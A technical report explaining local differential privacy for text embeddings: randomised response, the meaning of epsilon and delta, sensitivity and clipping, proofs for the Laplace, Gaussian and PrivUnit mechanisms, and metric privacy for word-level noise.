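# Local differential privacy for text embeddings: sensitivity, noise and the meaning of epsilon

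## Text embeddings and the promise of local differential privacy

A text embedding is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, that represents the meaning of a word, sentence or document. A model called an encoder computes the vector, which often has several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Software can then search and sort texts by comparing their vectors. For example, a help desk can find old tickets that resemble a new one even when they share hardly any words. *DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) describes how BERT, a widely used encoder, computes an embedding. BERT first gives a vector to each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its layers then adjust every vector based on the others, and a last step reduces them to a single vector, either by averaging them or by keeping the one that belongs to a special marker token.

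Embeddings often leave the machine of the person who wrote the text. An embedding service computes them from text, a vector database stores and searches them, and a training server collects them from many people to fit a new model. The operators of these systems can see the embeddings, and so can anyone who breaks in. People can't read an embedding directly, but an attacker with the right model can reconstruct much of the original text from it. Even partial information can do harm. Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022) note in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* that encoded text often reveals the author's gender, race or age, even when these are irrelevant to the task.

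Local differential privacy (LDP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a person's released data can reveal. Each person randomises their own data before anyone else receives it, and a number, epsilon, sets the limit. For embeddings, the user's device computes the vector, adds random noise and sends only the noisy result. If the embedding service received the raw text and added the noise itself, the noise would give no protection against the service. Du and colleagues and Maheshwari and colleagues therefore both have the user run the encoder, or at least the first part of the model, locally.

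### Randomised response

The idea is much older than embeddings, and it is easiest to see in a survey question with two possible answers. In 1965 Warner, in *Randomized Response*, was trying to deal with people who refuse sensitive questions or lie in reply to them. Warner's remedy was a spinner. The interviewer hands it over, and the respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight. With probability p it points to "true", and the respondent answers truthfully. Otherwise it points to "false", and the respondent gives the opposite answer. (In Warner's main version the spinner points to one of two groups and the respondent reports only whether it has hit the right one, which comes to the same thing statistically.)

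The interviewer never learns whether a particular "yes" is genuine, but can still estimate what share of the population belongs to the group, because p is known. Suppose p is 0.75 and 30% of the population belongs to the group. Three quarters of that 30% say yes truthfully and a quarter of the other 70% say yes falsely, so 22.5% plus 17.5%, or 40%, of respondents say yes. The interviewer sees only the 40% and can reverse the calculation to recover the 30%.

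Warner's method needs a larger sample than a fully truthful survey. By his figures, when the true proportion is one half and p is 0.75, it takes about 400 respondents to match the precision of 100 fully truthful ones. At p = 0.5 the answers carry no information, and at p = 1 the method is an ordinary survey. Almost fifty years later, Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013) proved in *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* that Warner's scheme is an optimal way to run a survey while keeping the answers private.

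Warner had no epsilon; differential privacy dates from 2006. The translation is short, though. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, set the probability of a truthful answer to

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

where ε is epsilon and e is about 2.718. For epsilon 1 that is 2.718 divided by 3.718, or 73%. For epsilon 10 it is 22,026 divided by 22,027, or 99.995%. So at epsilon 1 a respondent lies more than one time in four, and a "yes" is easy to disown. At epsilon 10 the respondent lies about once in 22,000 answers. A denial is still possible in principle, but nobody would believe it.

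The required sample size falls as epsilon rises. If the true proportion is one half, Warner's variance formula gives a sample about 400 times the ordinary size for epsilon 0.1 and 4.7 times for epsilon 1. For epsilon 10 the difference is too small to notice.

### The formal definition

Randomised response is one example of a randomised algorithm, usually written M, that takes a person's input x and produces a random output. M satisfies ε-LDP if, for every two inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

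Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Whatever output the observer receives, the probabilities that any two inputs x and x′ would have produced it differ by a factor of at most e^ε. In randomised response, a true yes is exactly e^ε times as likely as a true no to produce a "yes", so the scheme reaches this limit. At ε = 0 the output has the same distribution for all inputs, which gives perfect privacy but makes the output useless. As ε grows without limit, the guarantee disappears.

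Many methods for text satisfy a looser version, (ε, δ)-LDP:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Delta is a small probability by which the epsilon bound may fail, and a failure can reveal the user's entire text. For example, a program that publishes the text in full one time in a million and otherwise sends a blank satisfies the looser definition with epsilon 0 and delta one in a million. Delta therefore has to be tiny, and an epsilon reported without its delta is not very informative. When delta is zero, researchers call the guarantee pure LDP.

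In theory, the extra allowance of delta may gain nothing. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (Bun, Nelson and Stemmer, 2017) gives a general method for turning any one-round local protocol with a delta into a pure one with the same accuracy. (In one round, each user's message cannot depend on the server's replies.) Researchers who work on text still use delta, largely because Gaussian (bell-curve) noise can never satisfy the pure definition. An equally accurate pure protocol exists, but it may not be convenient to run on a 768-number vector.

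### Local and central models

Differential privacy began with the central model, in which a trusted curator holds everybody's raw data and adds noise only to what it publishes. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, gives a simple example of why the noise is necessary. If a curator publishes the exact average length of a set of private documents, an observer who knows the length of every document but one can work out the missing length by subtraction. Adding enough noise to the average makes the result of that subtraction unreliable.

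Central and local differential privacy use the same inequality but apply it to different pairs of datasets. Central differential privacy compares two neighbouring datasets, which differ in one person's record. In the local model, each person's data is a dataset of size one, and changing its only record can turn it into anything. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) explains that any two inputs are therefore neighbours. For example, a complaint about a landlord and a recipe for soup are neighbours, and so are a one-line note and a medical history.

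In the local model, users do not have to trust the curator. According to OpenDP's teaching page *The Local Model*, the guarantee holds even if the curator is actively hostile. Central methods cannot offer that. DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with differential privacy, adds noise to the updates that the model learns from. Du and colleagues point out that it often relies on a trusted party to hold the training texts, and that it adds no noise to the embeddings users later send to get a prediction.

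Local differential privacy gives much less accurate results than the central model, in which a trusted curator adds the noise. If a million people answer one yes/no question by randomised response at epsilon 1, the estimated number of true yeses is typically off by about 960. If the curator adds noise once to the real count at the same epsilon, the published figure is typically off by one or two people. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that some learning problems need exponentially more data under the local model than under the central one.

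An error of 960 in a million matters little in a survey, because the false answers average out over many people. A server that classifies a single embedding cannot average out the noise this way. Suppose it must decide whether one message is positive or negative, both are equally common, and the message arrives under pure LDP at epsilon 1. The definition then caps the accuracy of any classifier at 73%, which is also the probability of an honest answer in randomised response at that epsilon. A better classifier cannot exceed this cap, because the guarantee limits how well anyone can distinguish between two inputs.

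*The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) describes the two usual ways of loosening local differential privacy. People either choose a larger epsilon than they would accept in the central model or use a relaxed guarantee such as metric privacy, which keeps similar texts hard to tell apart but gives weaker protection the more two texts differ.

### Reading epsilon as odds

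The inequality limits how much the output can help an observer guess the input. Suppose the observer has two candidate inputs in mind and assigns odds between them before seeing the output. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. Under pure LDP that ratio never exceeds e^ε, so the odds can change by at most a factor of e^ε.

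In Habernal's flight-booking example, an observer who receives a privatised request for a ticket from Tacoma to San Jose must allow that the customer may really have asked about Phoenix to San Diego, or Columbus to Indianapolis. If the observer thought Phoenix and Columbus equally likely beforehand, the odds between them can reach 2.7 to 1 at epsilon 1. If the observer already favoured Phoenix by 9 to 1, perhaps because the customer lives there, the odds can reach about 24 to 1. Epsilon limits only how much the request can change the odds, and this limit holds whatever the observer knew beforehand.

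| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds (e^ε) | Best possible accuracy when guessing between two equally likely inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 100%, to more than 40 decimal places |

The accuracy column follows from a bound that Duchi and colleagues give on the error of any test between two inputs. They concentrate on epsilons between 0 and 1, which they regard as reasonable levels of risk. The table shows why. At an epsilon of 1, the guarantee leaves an observer in substantial doubt about which input was used. At 10 the guaranteed doubt is almost gone, and at 100 the guarantee rules out nothing of practical importance.

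The factor is an upper bound, and a given mechanism may leak much less than its epsilon allows, so a large epsilon leaves privacy unproven without showing that the text is exposed. An observer who has to pick one text from a very large pool of candidates also starts with a low chance of guessing correctly. When delta is above zero, however, rare outputs can exceed the bound. In the one-in-a-million program above, an observer who receives the full text knows it with certainty, although epsilon is 0.

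### Post-processing and composition

Two rules determine what happens to the guarantee after the noisy embedding leaves the device.

Under the post-processing rule, no computation on a privatised output can weaken its guarantee. This is because any result of a later computation corresponds to some set of outputs of M, and the definition already covers every such set. A server can therefore store a noised embedding, train on it, try to remove the noise or pass it to a stranger, and epsilon stays the same. The rule makes LDP attractive for training, since it lets Du and colleagues run an ordinary training procedure on noisy embeddings without further privacy accounting. It also covers attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet. But it applies only to computations on the privatised output, so if the raw text is also kept in a log file, the guarantee does not protect that copy.

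Composition is the rule that the epsilons of repeated releases about the same input add up, as do their deltas. For example, ten analyses at epsilon 0.1 have a total epsilon of 1. This is why epsilon is often called a "privacy budget". The example comes from *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST that a final version replaced in March 2025.

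Privacy loss adds up over repeated releases because independent noise averages out. If one person answers the same yes/no question eleven times, with fresh noise at epsilon 1 each time, a single answer is true 73% of the time, but the majority of the eleven is right about 95% of the time. The total epsilon is 11, and in the worst case, when all eleven answers agree, the odds reach e^11, or about 60,000 to 1. Simple addition can overstate the loss over many releases. Bun and colleagues note that if one accepts a small delta, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases.

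If a user's device embeds the same document every week and adds new noise each time, the user's privacy loss grows with each release. The device can avoid this by drawing the noise once, storing the noisy vector and sending that same vector whenever the server requests it. Resending the vector is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss.

### The unit of protection

An epsilon means little without a stated unit of protection, which is what counts as one input. For text, the unit may be a word, a sentence, a document or everything a person writes. Near and Darais treat a guarantee as having two parts, the unit and the privacy parameters, and warn that guarantees with the same epsilon are not comparable if their units differ.

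Many methods for text add noise to each word separately, and Mattern and colleagues show how this weakens the privacy guarantee for the whole sentence. In a 20-word sentence with an epsilon of 10 per word, the noise on each word is independent, so the probability of the whole output is the product of 20 probabilities. Switching to a different sentence can change each of them by a factor of up to e^10, so it can change the product by up to (e^10)^20 = e^200. The epsilon for the sentence is therefore up to 200, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 7 × 10^86. Keeping the sentence to a total epsilon of 10 would require an epsilon of 0.5 per word.

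For two 20-word sentences that differ in a single word, epsilon is 10, so an observer who knows the other 19 words learns no more about the remaining one than the word-level guarantee allows. Epsilon reaches 200 only when the sentences differ in every position, which is the relevant case for someone asking what the message was about.

Adding noise word by word also reveals sentence length, whatever the epsilon. The output has as many words as the input, so an observer can tell a 4-word sentence from a 20-word one with certainty. Mattern and colleagues point out that this makes pure LDP over all sentences impossible, and that approximate LDP would need a delta of 1, which guarantees no privacy. The privacy claim for such methods usually covers only sentences of equal length.

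Du and colleagues choose the whole sequence of tokens as their unit, which avoids the multiplication by 20. Their basic guarantee does not cover a training text's label, such as whether a review is positive, on the grounds that labels can often be public. Where the label is also sensitive, they randomise it with Warner's method. Even a sentence-level guarantee is narrower than people would probably assume, because they write more than one sentence. Someone who sends fifty sentences about the same illness, each at epsilon 10, has a combined epsilon bound of 500.

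## Mathematical proofs: scaling noise to sensitivity

The amount of noise needed to protect an embedding depends on how far apart two embeddings can be. Suppose one message has the embedding (0, 0) and another has (1000, 0). If the noise typically moved each number by 5, an observer could still easily tell which message the user sent. Proofs of local differential privacy for embeddings therefore start from the sensitivity, the largest distance between the embeddings of any two inputs, and scale the noise in proportion to it.

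### L1 and L2 sensitivity

The L1 distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding entries. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), the differences are 1.2 and 1.6, so the L1 distance is 2.8 and the L2 distance is 2. A vector's L1 or L2 length is its L1 or L2 distance from the zero vector. Below, "length" alone means L2 length.

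Write f(x) for the vector that the user's device computes from a text x before it adds any noise. The two sensitivities are

Δ₁ = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁

Δ₂ = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂

where the maximum runs over every pair of texts x and x′.

The sensitivity of a simple statistic is obvious. *Research Challenges in Designing Differentially Private Text Generation Mechanisms* (Feyisetan, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of counting the people who have some property. One more person can raise the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. Text has no such natural limit, and because sensitivity is a maximum, the most unusual inputs determine how much noise is added to every input. In the word-level method the paper discusses, "drunk", which has over 2,000 possible synonyms that help conceal it, gets about as much noise as the very rare word "nudiustertian".

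### Bounding the encoder's output

Nobody knows the sensitivity of a typical encoder, and it may not be finite. Habernal describes an encoder's output vectors as unbounded. Du and colleagues point out that some layers of a language model may not be Lipschitz, which would mean that no constant limits how much the output can change relative to a change in the input.

The guarantee has to hold for texts that nobody has written yet, including nonsense strings composed to produce an extreme vector. Measuring the largest distance among a million embedded texts therefore would not bound the sensitivity.

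The device has to enforce a bound itself. One way is clipping, which uses a fixed maximum length C:

clip(v) = v · min(1, C / ‖v‖₂)

Clipping leaves a vector unchanged if its length is at most C, and otherwise shrinks it to length C without changing its direction. Normalising instead divides every vector by its own length, so that all of them have length 1. Any two clipped vectors are at most 2C apart, because each is at most C from zero. Normalised vectors are at most 2 apart, a distance they reach when they point in opposite directions.

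Du and colleagues normalise the embeddings, and compare this to gradient clipping in DP-SGD. Normalising discards a vector's length, but search by cosine similarity (a score from −1 to 1 for how closely two vectors' directions agree) doesn't use the length. Clipping keeps some of the length information but requires choosing a maximum length, C. A large C means more noise for every vector, and a small one shortens many vectors to the same length. C must also be chosen from public data or guessed, because a C computed on the device from the user's text would reveal something about that text.

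*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) takes another approach to a related problem, releasing a noisy sum of many embeddings. The worst-case sensitivity is unbounded there too, and noise scaled to it would make the sum useless. The paper instead uses a bound that the data will exceed only with negligible probability, and adds that probability to delta. This is harder to justify in the local model, where the guarantee is supposed to protect the person whose text is unusual.

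### A 768-number embedding

This example uses an embedding of 768 numbers, the size BERT-base produces, normalised to length 1. The L2 sensitivity is 2, as above, and the target epsilon is 1.

The L1 sensitivity is much larger, at 2√768, or about 55.4. Among vectors of L2 length 1, the L1 length is greatest when every entry has the same size, which here is 1/√768. The absolute values of the 768 entries then add up to √768, and the L1 distance between such a vector and its opposite is twice that. Habernal proves that, in general, clipping vectors with n entries to L2 length C gives an L1 sensitivity of 2C√n.

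The figures for this example, here and below, are this report's own calculations from the published formulas.

### The Laplace mechanism

The Laplace mechanism adds independent random noise to each entry of the vector. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its density at t is

(1/2b) · e^(−|t|/b)

where b, the scale, controls the spread. The mechanism sets b to the L1 sensitivity divided by epsilon:

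b = Δ₁ / ε

An example with one number shows why the Laplace shape works. Suppose the true value is either 0 or 1 and the noise scale b is 1. An output of 3 has density e^(−3)/2 when the truth is 0 and e^(−2)/2 when the truth is 1, so the ratio is e, or about 2.7. For an output of 10, the ratio is still e. Outputs further out are rarer under both values, but in the same proportion, so no output's density under one value is more than e times its density under the other.

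Habernal writes out the full proof in an appendix. It does the same for a whole vector, starting from any two texts x and x′ and any possible output z, a list of n numbers.

Step 1. The noise on each entry is independent, so the density of z given x is a product over the entries:

p(z | x) = ∏ (1/2b) · e^(−|f(x)ᵢ − zᵢ| / b)

Step 2. Divide this by the same expression for x′. The factors 1/2b cancel, and the exponents add up:

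p(z | x) / p(z | x′) = exp( (1/b) · Σ ( |f(x′)ᵢ − zᵢ| − |f(x)ᵢ − zᵢ| ) )

Step 3. By the triangle inequality, the distances from zᵢ to f(x)ᵢ and from zᵢ to f(x′)ᵢ differ by at most |f(x)ᵢ − f(x′)ᵢ|. Each term in the sum is therefore at most that large.

Step 4. Adding up these limits gives the L1 distance between f(x) and f(x′), which is at most Δ₁ by definition. So

p(z | x) / p(z | x′) ≤ e^(Δ₁/b)

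Step 5. Since b = Δ₁/ε, the right-hand side is e^ε. This holds at every output z, so it also holds for the total probability of any set of outputs, which is the definition of pure ε-LDP. ∎

Z drops out at step 3, so the bound holds for every output. Only step 4 uses the sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is ten times the value in the formula, the same argument proves the bound only for an epsilon ten times as large.

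For the 768-number embedding at epsilon 1, b is 55.4, so the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of about 78, while the entries average about 0.036 in size. The noise vector has a length of about 2,170, compared with 1 for the embedding.

Maheshwari and colleagues normalise to an L1 length of 1 instead. The L1 sensitivity is then only 2, whatever the dimension, and b is 2/ε. This reduces the noise by a factor of 28, but it also shrinks the signal. If the entries are all the same size, each becomes 1/768 and the vector's L2 length falls to 0.036. At ε = 1 the noise has a length of about 78, so the ratio of noise to signal is again about 2,170.

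Other shapes of vector do gain something. A vector whose entries follow a bell curve, which is closer to what an encoder produces, gets noise about 1,730 times its length. A vector with a single non-zero entry would get noise only 78 times its length, but most entries of a dense embedding are non-zero.

### The Gaussian mechanism

The Gaussian mechanism adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each entry. This noise has the same distribution in every direction, so for a given σ, privacy depends only on the straight-line distance between f(x) and f(x′). The mechanism therefore uses the L2 sensitivity, which is 2 here, rather than the L1 sensitivity of 55.4.

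Gaussian noise cannot give a pure guarantee. The tails of a bell curve fall off faster and faster, so the ratio between two shifted curves grows without limit far from the centre, and a rare output can be far more likely under one text than another. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, describe how often this happens using the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at the output that occurs. For two vectors at distance D, the privacy loss follows a bell curve with mean D²/2σ² and variance D²/σ². Delta has to account for the part of that curve beyond epsilon.

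The classical formula for the noise is

σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The theorem behind the classical Gaussian mechanism covers only epsilons between 0 and 1. With sensitivity 2 and delta 0.00001, it gives a σ of about 9.7 as epsilon approaches 1.

Balle and Wang found that the formula fails in two ways. For small epsilons it gives far more noise than necessary, by several orders of magnitude as epsilon approaches 0. For large epsilons it gives too little. They proved that, for any delta of practical interest, Gaussian noise needs

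σ ≥ Δ₂ / √(2ε)

This floor falls in proportion to 1/√ε, while the classical σ falls in proportion to 1/ε. At a delta of 0.00001, the classical σ drops below the floor at an epsilon of about 47, but it is already too small at lower epsilons. At epsilon 10, the formula gives a σ of 0.97 where 1.0 is necessary, which makes the true delta more than twice the intended 0.00001.

Their replacement, the analytic Gaussian mechanism, uses an exact condition. Gaussian noise satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

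Φ(Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) ≤ δ

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is at most t. The first term is the probability that the privacy loss exceeds epsilon. The second subtracts what the factor e^ε already allows for. No neat formula gives σ, so a computer searches for the smallest value that satisfies the condition.

For the 768-number embedding at epsilon 1 and delta 0.00001, σ is about 7.5. The first term is 0.000161 and the second is 0.000151, so their difference is 0.00001, equal to delta. The noise vector has a length of about 207, compared with 268 for the classical formula and 2,170 for Laplace noise.

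Comparing the noise's length of 207 with the signal's length of 1 overstates the damage for some uses. When a search engine ranks documents by their inner product with the noisy vector, only the noise along each document's direction affects the score. That noise has a standard deviation of σ = 7.5, while the true inner products lie between −1 and 1, so the ranking from a single query is still useless.

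### What noise of 0.01 amounts to

Some defences for embeddings use a small amount of noise that does not spoil search, instead of scaling the noise to sensitivity. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) built an attack that reconstructs text from its embedding and tested Gaussian noise as a simple defence. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry reduced search quality by only 2%, while the attack's score for matching the original wording fell to 13% of its original value. They treated the noise level as a setting to tune and suggested that a small amount might be a straightforward defence against naive attacks.

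Balle and Wang's condition can also be used to calculate epsilon from the noise. For vectors of length 1, the sensitivity is 2, so with σ = 0.01 the floor above requires an epsilon of at least 2²/(2 × 0.01²), or 20,000. Solving the exact condition at delta 0.00001 gives about 20,850. This is again this report's own calculation, and it assumes unit length. The defence as Morris and colleagues write it has no clipping step, so epsilon can't be calculated without a limit on the vectors' length.

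| Noise per entry (standard deviation) | Length of the noise | Epsilon at delta 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | about 2,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | about 21,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | about 284 |
| 1.0 | 28 | about 10 |
| 7.5 | 207 | 1 |

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports a standard search-quality score for the first three rows, using an encoder called GTR. The score stayed at around 0.3 with noise of 0.001 or 0.01 and fell to about 0 with noise of 0.1. So on that encoder, search stopped working while epsilon was still in the hundreds.

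At this noise level, the classical formula gives an epsilon of about 970, which looks bad but less absurd. That figure is wrong, because at σ = 0.01 and epsilon 970 the true delta is practically 1, so there is no guarantee at all. The mistake is easy to make, since the formula is short and many papers print it. Standard software doesn't help much with epsilons this large either. TensorFlow's calibration function, *tff.analytics.differential_privacy.analytic_gauss_stddev*, only accepts epsilons up to 500, because larger ones cause numerical overflow. An epsilon of 500 corresponds to noise of about 0.07 per entry, seven times the amount in the proposed defence.

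The epsilon of 21,000 comes from a pair of exactly opposite vectors, which real texts may never produce. If one could prove that every pair of embeddings from some encoder has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, the sensitivity would drop from 2 to 0.63 and epsilon to about 2,270. That is still far too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

The distribution of the privacy loss also gives the exact probability that an observer confuses two known candidates, without relying on a loose bound. Suppose two texts have embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.99. An observer who has the encoder and both texts, and receives a noisy vector with σ = 0.01, picks the wrong text less than once in a trillion tries. At σ = 7.5, the observer guesses correctly only about 55% of the time even if the two embeddings are exactly opposite, well below the 73% that pure LDP allows at epsilon 1.

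Noise of 0.01 may still stop some attacks. Reconstructing a text from scratch is harder than choosing between two candidates, and the drop to 13% is evidence that the noise hinders one attack. Unlike a proof, this result doesn't rule out a better attack.

### Why dimension drives the cost

To tell two candidate texts apart, an observer needs to look only along the line that joins their vectors. The observer could have any two texts in mind, so the device has to add enough noise along every possible line. With Gaussian noise, the amount along each line does not depend on the dimension, but the noise fills 768 perpendicular directions, so its total length is √768 × 7.5, or about 207. With Laplace noise, the scale per entry also grows with the square root of the dimension, so the total length grows in direct proportion to the dimension (2√2 · n/ε, for n entries).

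The problem gets worse if the device sends a vector for every token. A text of 128 tokens has 128 × 768, or 98,304, numbers. If the device normalises the whole table to length 1, Gaussian noise at epsilon 1 has a length of about 2,340. Du and colleagues tried adding less noise to the more important rows or columns. They found that the privacy guarantee depends on the directions where the noise is weakest, so extra noise elsewhere adds no privacy, and equal noise everywhere may already be the best general choice.

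An embedding with fewer numbers needs less noise. If the device reduced the embedding to 64 numbers and normalised it again, Laplace noise at epsilon 1 would have a length of about 181 instead of 2,170, and Gaussian noise about 60 instead of 207. But the reduction loses part of the meaning, and the noise would still be many times larger than the signal.

PrivUnit, a method for vectors of length 1, reduces the error without dropping any of the vector's numbers. It works like Warner's spinner on the surface of a sphere. The device defines a cap containing all directions within some angle of the true vector. It picks a random direction from inside the cap with probability p, and from outside it otherwise. It then multiplies that direction by a constant, so that the output equals the true vector on average, and sends the result.

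The privacy proof takes one line. If the outside makes up a share q of the sphere, any direction is at most

p·q / ((1 − p)(1 − q))

times as likely under one input as under another, so the device chooses p and q to keep this at or below e^ε. When the cap is exactly half the sphere and epsilon is 1, p is 73%, the same as the chance of an honest answer in randomised response. The vector that the device sends then has a length of about 75. With the best choice of cap the length is about 70.

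*Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (Asi, Feldman and Talwar, 2022) proves that PrivUnit with the best p and cap has the smallest worst-case squared error among all one-round methods that satisfy pure ε-LDP and are correct on average.

| Mechanism, for a 768-number vector of length 1 | Delta | Typical error at epsilon 1 | Typical error at epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
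| Laplace | 0 | 2,170 | 217 |
| Gaussian (analytic) | 0.00001 | 207 | 28 |
| PrivUnit | 0 | 70 | about 9 |

At epsilon 1, PrivUnit adds about thirty times less noise than the Laplace mechanism and has no delta. Its noise is still 70 times larger than the signal, and the optimality proof rules out any unbiased method that would close the gap. The squared error is proportional to the dimension divided by ε² when ε is small, and to the dimension divided by ε when ε is large. Later work has not removed the dimension from this formula. *Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (2023) builds on a variant of PrivUnit that replaces the sphere with a bell curve. *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation* (2026) proves that in one limiting case the constant in front of the dimension cannot fall below π/2 for large dimensions, whichever cap the device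 uses. These methods are designed for estimating averages over many people, not for recovering one person's vector.

Another idea is to cut off the tails of the noise, since extreme values add a lot to its length. Feyisetan and colleagues proposed truncated noise as a possible improvement, and *Private Language Models via Truncated Laplacian Mechanism* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for word embeddings. But if the noise is bounded, some outputs are possible for one word and impossible for another, so an observer who receives such an output can rule out the second word with certainty. Delta has to cover the probability of such outputs.

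The proof by Huang and colleagues appears to get this probability wrong. It multiplies the small probabilities for all the entries, as though an output had to fall outside the other word's range in every entry at once, but falling outside in a single entry is enough to reveal the word. With their settings of 300 entries and a delta of 4^(−300), two vectors that differ in one entry by the largest amount that clipping allows can be told apart this way about a quarter of the time. The true delta would then be at least about 0.25, so the method would not provide both the small error and the privacy claimed for it.

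Laplace noise is usually paired with the L1 distance, but *Lap2* (2026) gives a way to use it with L2 clipping in DP-SGD. In fine-tuning image models, this method was more accurate than both Gaussian noise and ordinary Laplace noise, which consistently did poorly. These results are for gradients over a whole training run and may not carry over to the release of a single embedding.

### What a proof covers

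The proof of the Laplace mechanism makes no assumptions about the attacker, so it holds against every attacker, even one who knows the encoder, the clipping length and the exact distribution of the noise. Balle and Wang recommend that legitimate users use their knowledge of the noise distribution to remove some of the noise. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing.

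An attacker gains little by denoising the embedding at epsilon 1. A standard estimate pulls each noisy number towards zero, moving it further when the noise is larger relative to the signal. For the 768-number embedding with σ = 7.5, and assuming normally distributed entries, the best such estimate multiplies every number by about 0.00002. This reduces the error from 207 to about 1, but guessing a vector of zeros without using the data also gives an error of 1.

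The proof covers only the function it analyzes, and only if the sensitivity bound it uses is correct. If that bound is too low, the noise is too small and the stated epsilon is false, as happened with two published text methods, ADePT and DPNR. The stated epsilon is also false if the code skips clipping for some inputs, or if it uses a predictable random number generator, which would let an observer regenerate the noise and subtract it. The proof applies only to the vector f(x), so adding noise to the embedding doesn't hide when a device sent the message, how many messages it sent or which account they came from.

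A proof of local differential privacy can be just as sound for a very large epsilon as for an epsilon of 1. For example, clipping a vector to length 1 and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each coordinate satisfies local differential privacy with epsilon 21,000 and delta 0.00001.

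## Mathematical proofs: guarantees that weaken with distance

The noise in the calculations above is so large because plain LDP treats any two texts as neighbours, however different they are. A server that receives the output can't learn what the message was about, so it also can't classify the message or find similar ones.

Single words have the same problem. GloVe, a public set of word embeddings, covers 400,000 words. With randomised response over a list that long, the device reports the true word with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 399,999), and otherwise reports one of the other words at random. At epsilon 1 it reports the true word about seven times in a million, and at epsilon 10 about 5% of the time. The replacement is hardly ever a synonym, because synonyms make up a tiny share of the list. Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via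 Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, rejected plain LDP for text for these reasons.

They turned to metric privacy, which lets the protection fade as two inputs grow further apart. A mechanism M satisfies it if, for every two inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Here d is a metric, a distance that is zero only between identical inputs, is the same in both directions, and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. If d is 1 for every pair of different inputs, the formula is the definition of plain LDP. With any other metric, each pair of inputs has its own epsilon, equal to ε times the distance between them.

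### From places to words

The idea became popular through location data. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) considers a person in Paris who wants a list of nearby restaurants without telling the service exactly where they are. Plain LDP would make the request useless, since a person in London would have to send nearly the same one. Under metric privacy, the user chooses a radius and a level of protection within it. For example, they might accept that the odds between any two points 1 km apart can at most double, which gives an epsilon of 0.69 per kilometre. Over the 340 km from Paris to London, the odds can change by a factor of up to 2^340, so the service can learn the city but remains unsure of the street.

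Their mechanism, planar Laplace noise, moves the user's position in a random direction by a random distance. The probability density at a given point falls off as e^(−ε · distance). The distance moved follows a Gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and averages 2/ε, or 2.9 km in this example. As with repeated releases under plain LDP, reporting n places with independent noise multiplies epsilon by n.

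*Private Social Network Data Sharing* (2017) is an early application of the same definition to text, using vectors that record which keywords each user writes. Feyisetan and Drake's group then applied it to word embeddings, where the distance between words roughly reflects how much their meanings differ.

### The nearest-word mechanism

The word-level mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues has three steps:

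1. Look up the word's embedding φ(w) in a public table.
2. Add a random vector z whose density is proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is its length.
3. Output the word whose embedding is closest to the result.

In the setting they describe, a trusted curator runs these steps before passing the words to an analyst, but a user's device could run them just as well. The output is ordinary words, so existing software can process it without changes.

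The privacy proof resembles the one for the Laplace mechanism. Take two words w and w′ and any point z in the embedding space. The ratio of the densities at z is

e^(ε · (‖z − φ(w′)‖ − ‖z − φ(w)‖))

By the triangle inequality, the difference in brackets is at most ‖φ(w) − φ(w′)‖, the distance between the two words. So the ratio is at most e^(ε · d(w, w′)) at every point. Step 3 is post-processing. For a sentence, the mechanism treats each word independently, and the distance between two sentences of equal length is the sum of the distances between the words in matching positions. ∎

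To draw the noise, a program picks a random direction and then a length from a Gamma distribution. For vectors with n numbers, the length has mean n/ε and standard deviation √n/ε. At ε = 10, the average length of the noise is 76.8 for a 768-number embedding and 1.6 for a 16-number embedding.

The noise is long even though its density is highest at zero, because there is far more space at a large distance from zero than at a small one. In 768 dimensions, the surface area of a sphere grows with the 767th power of its radius, and this growth outweighs the exponential decline in density until the length reaches about 77.

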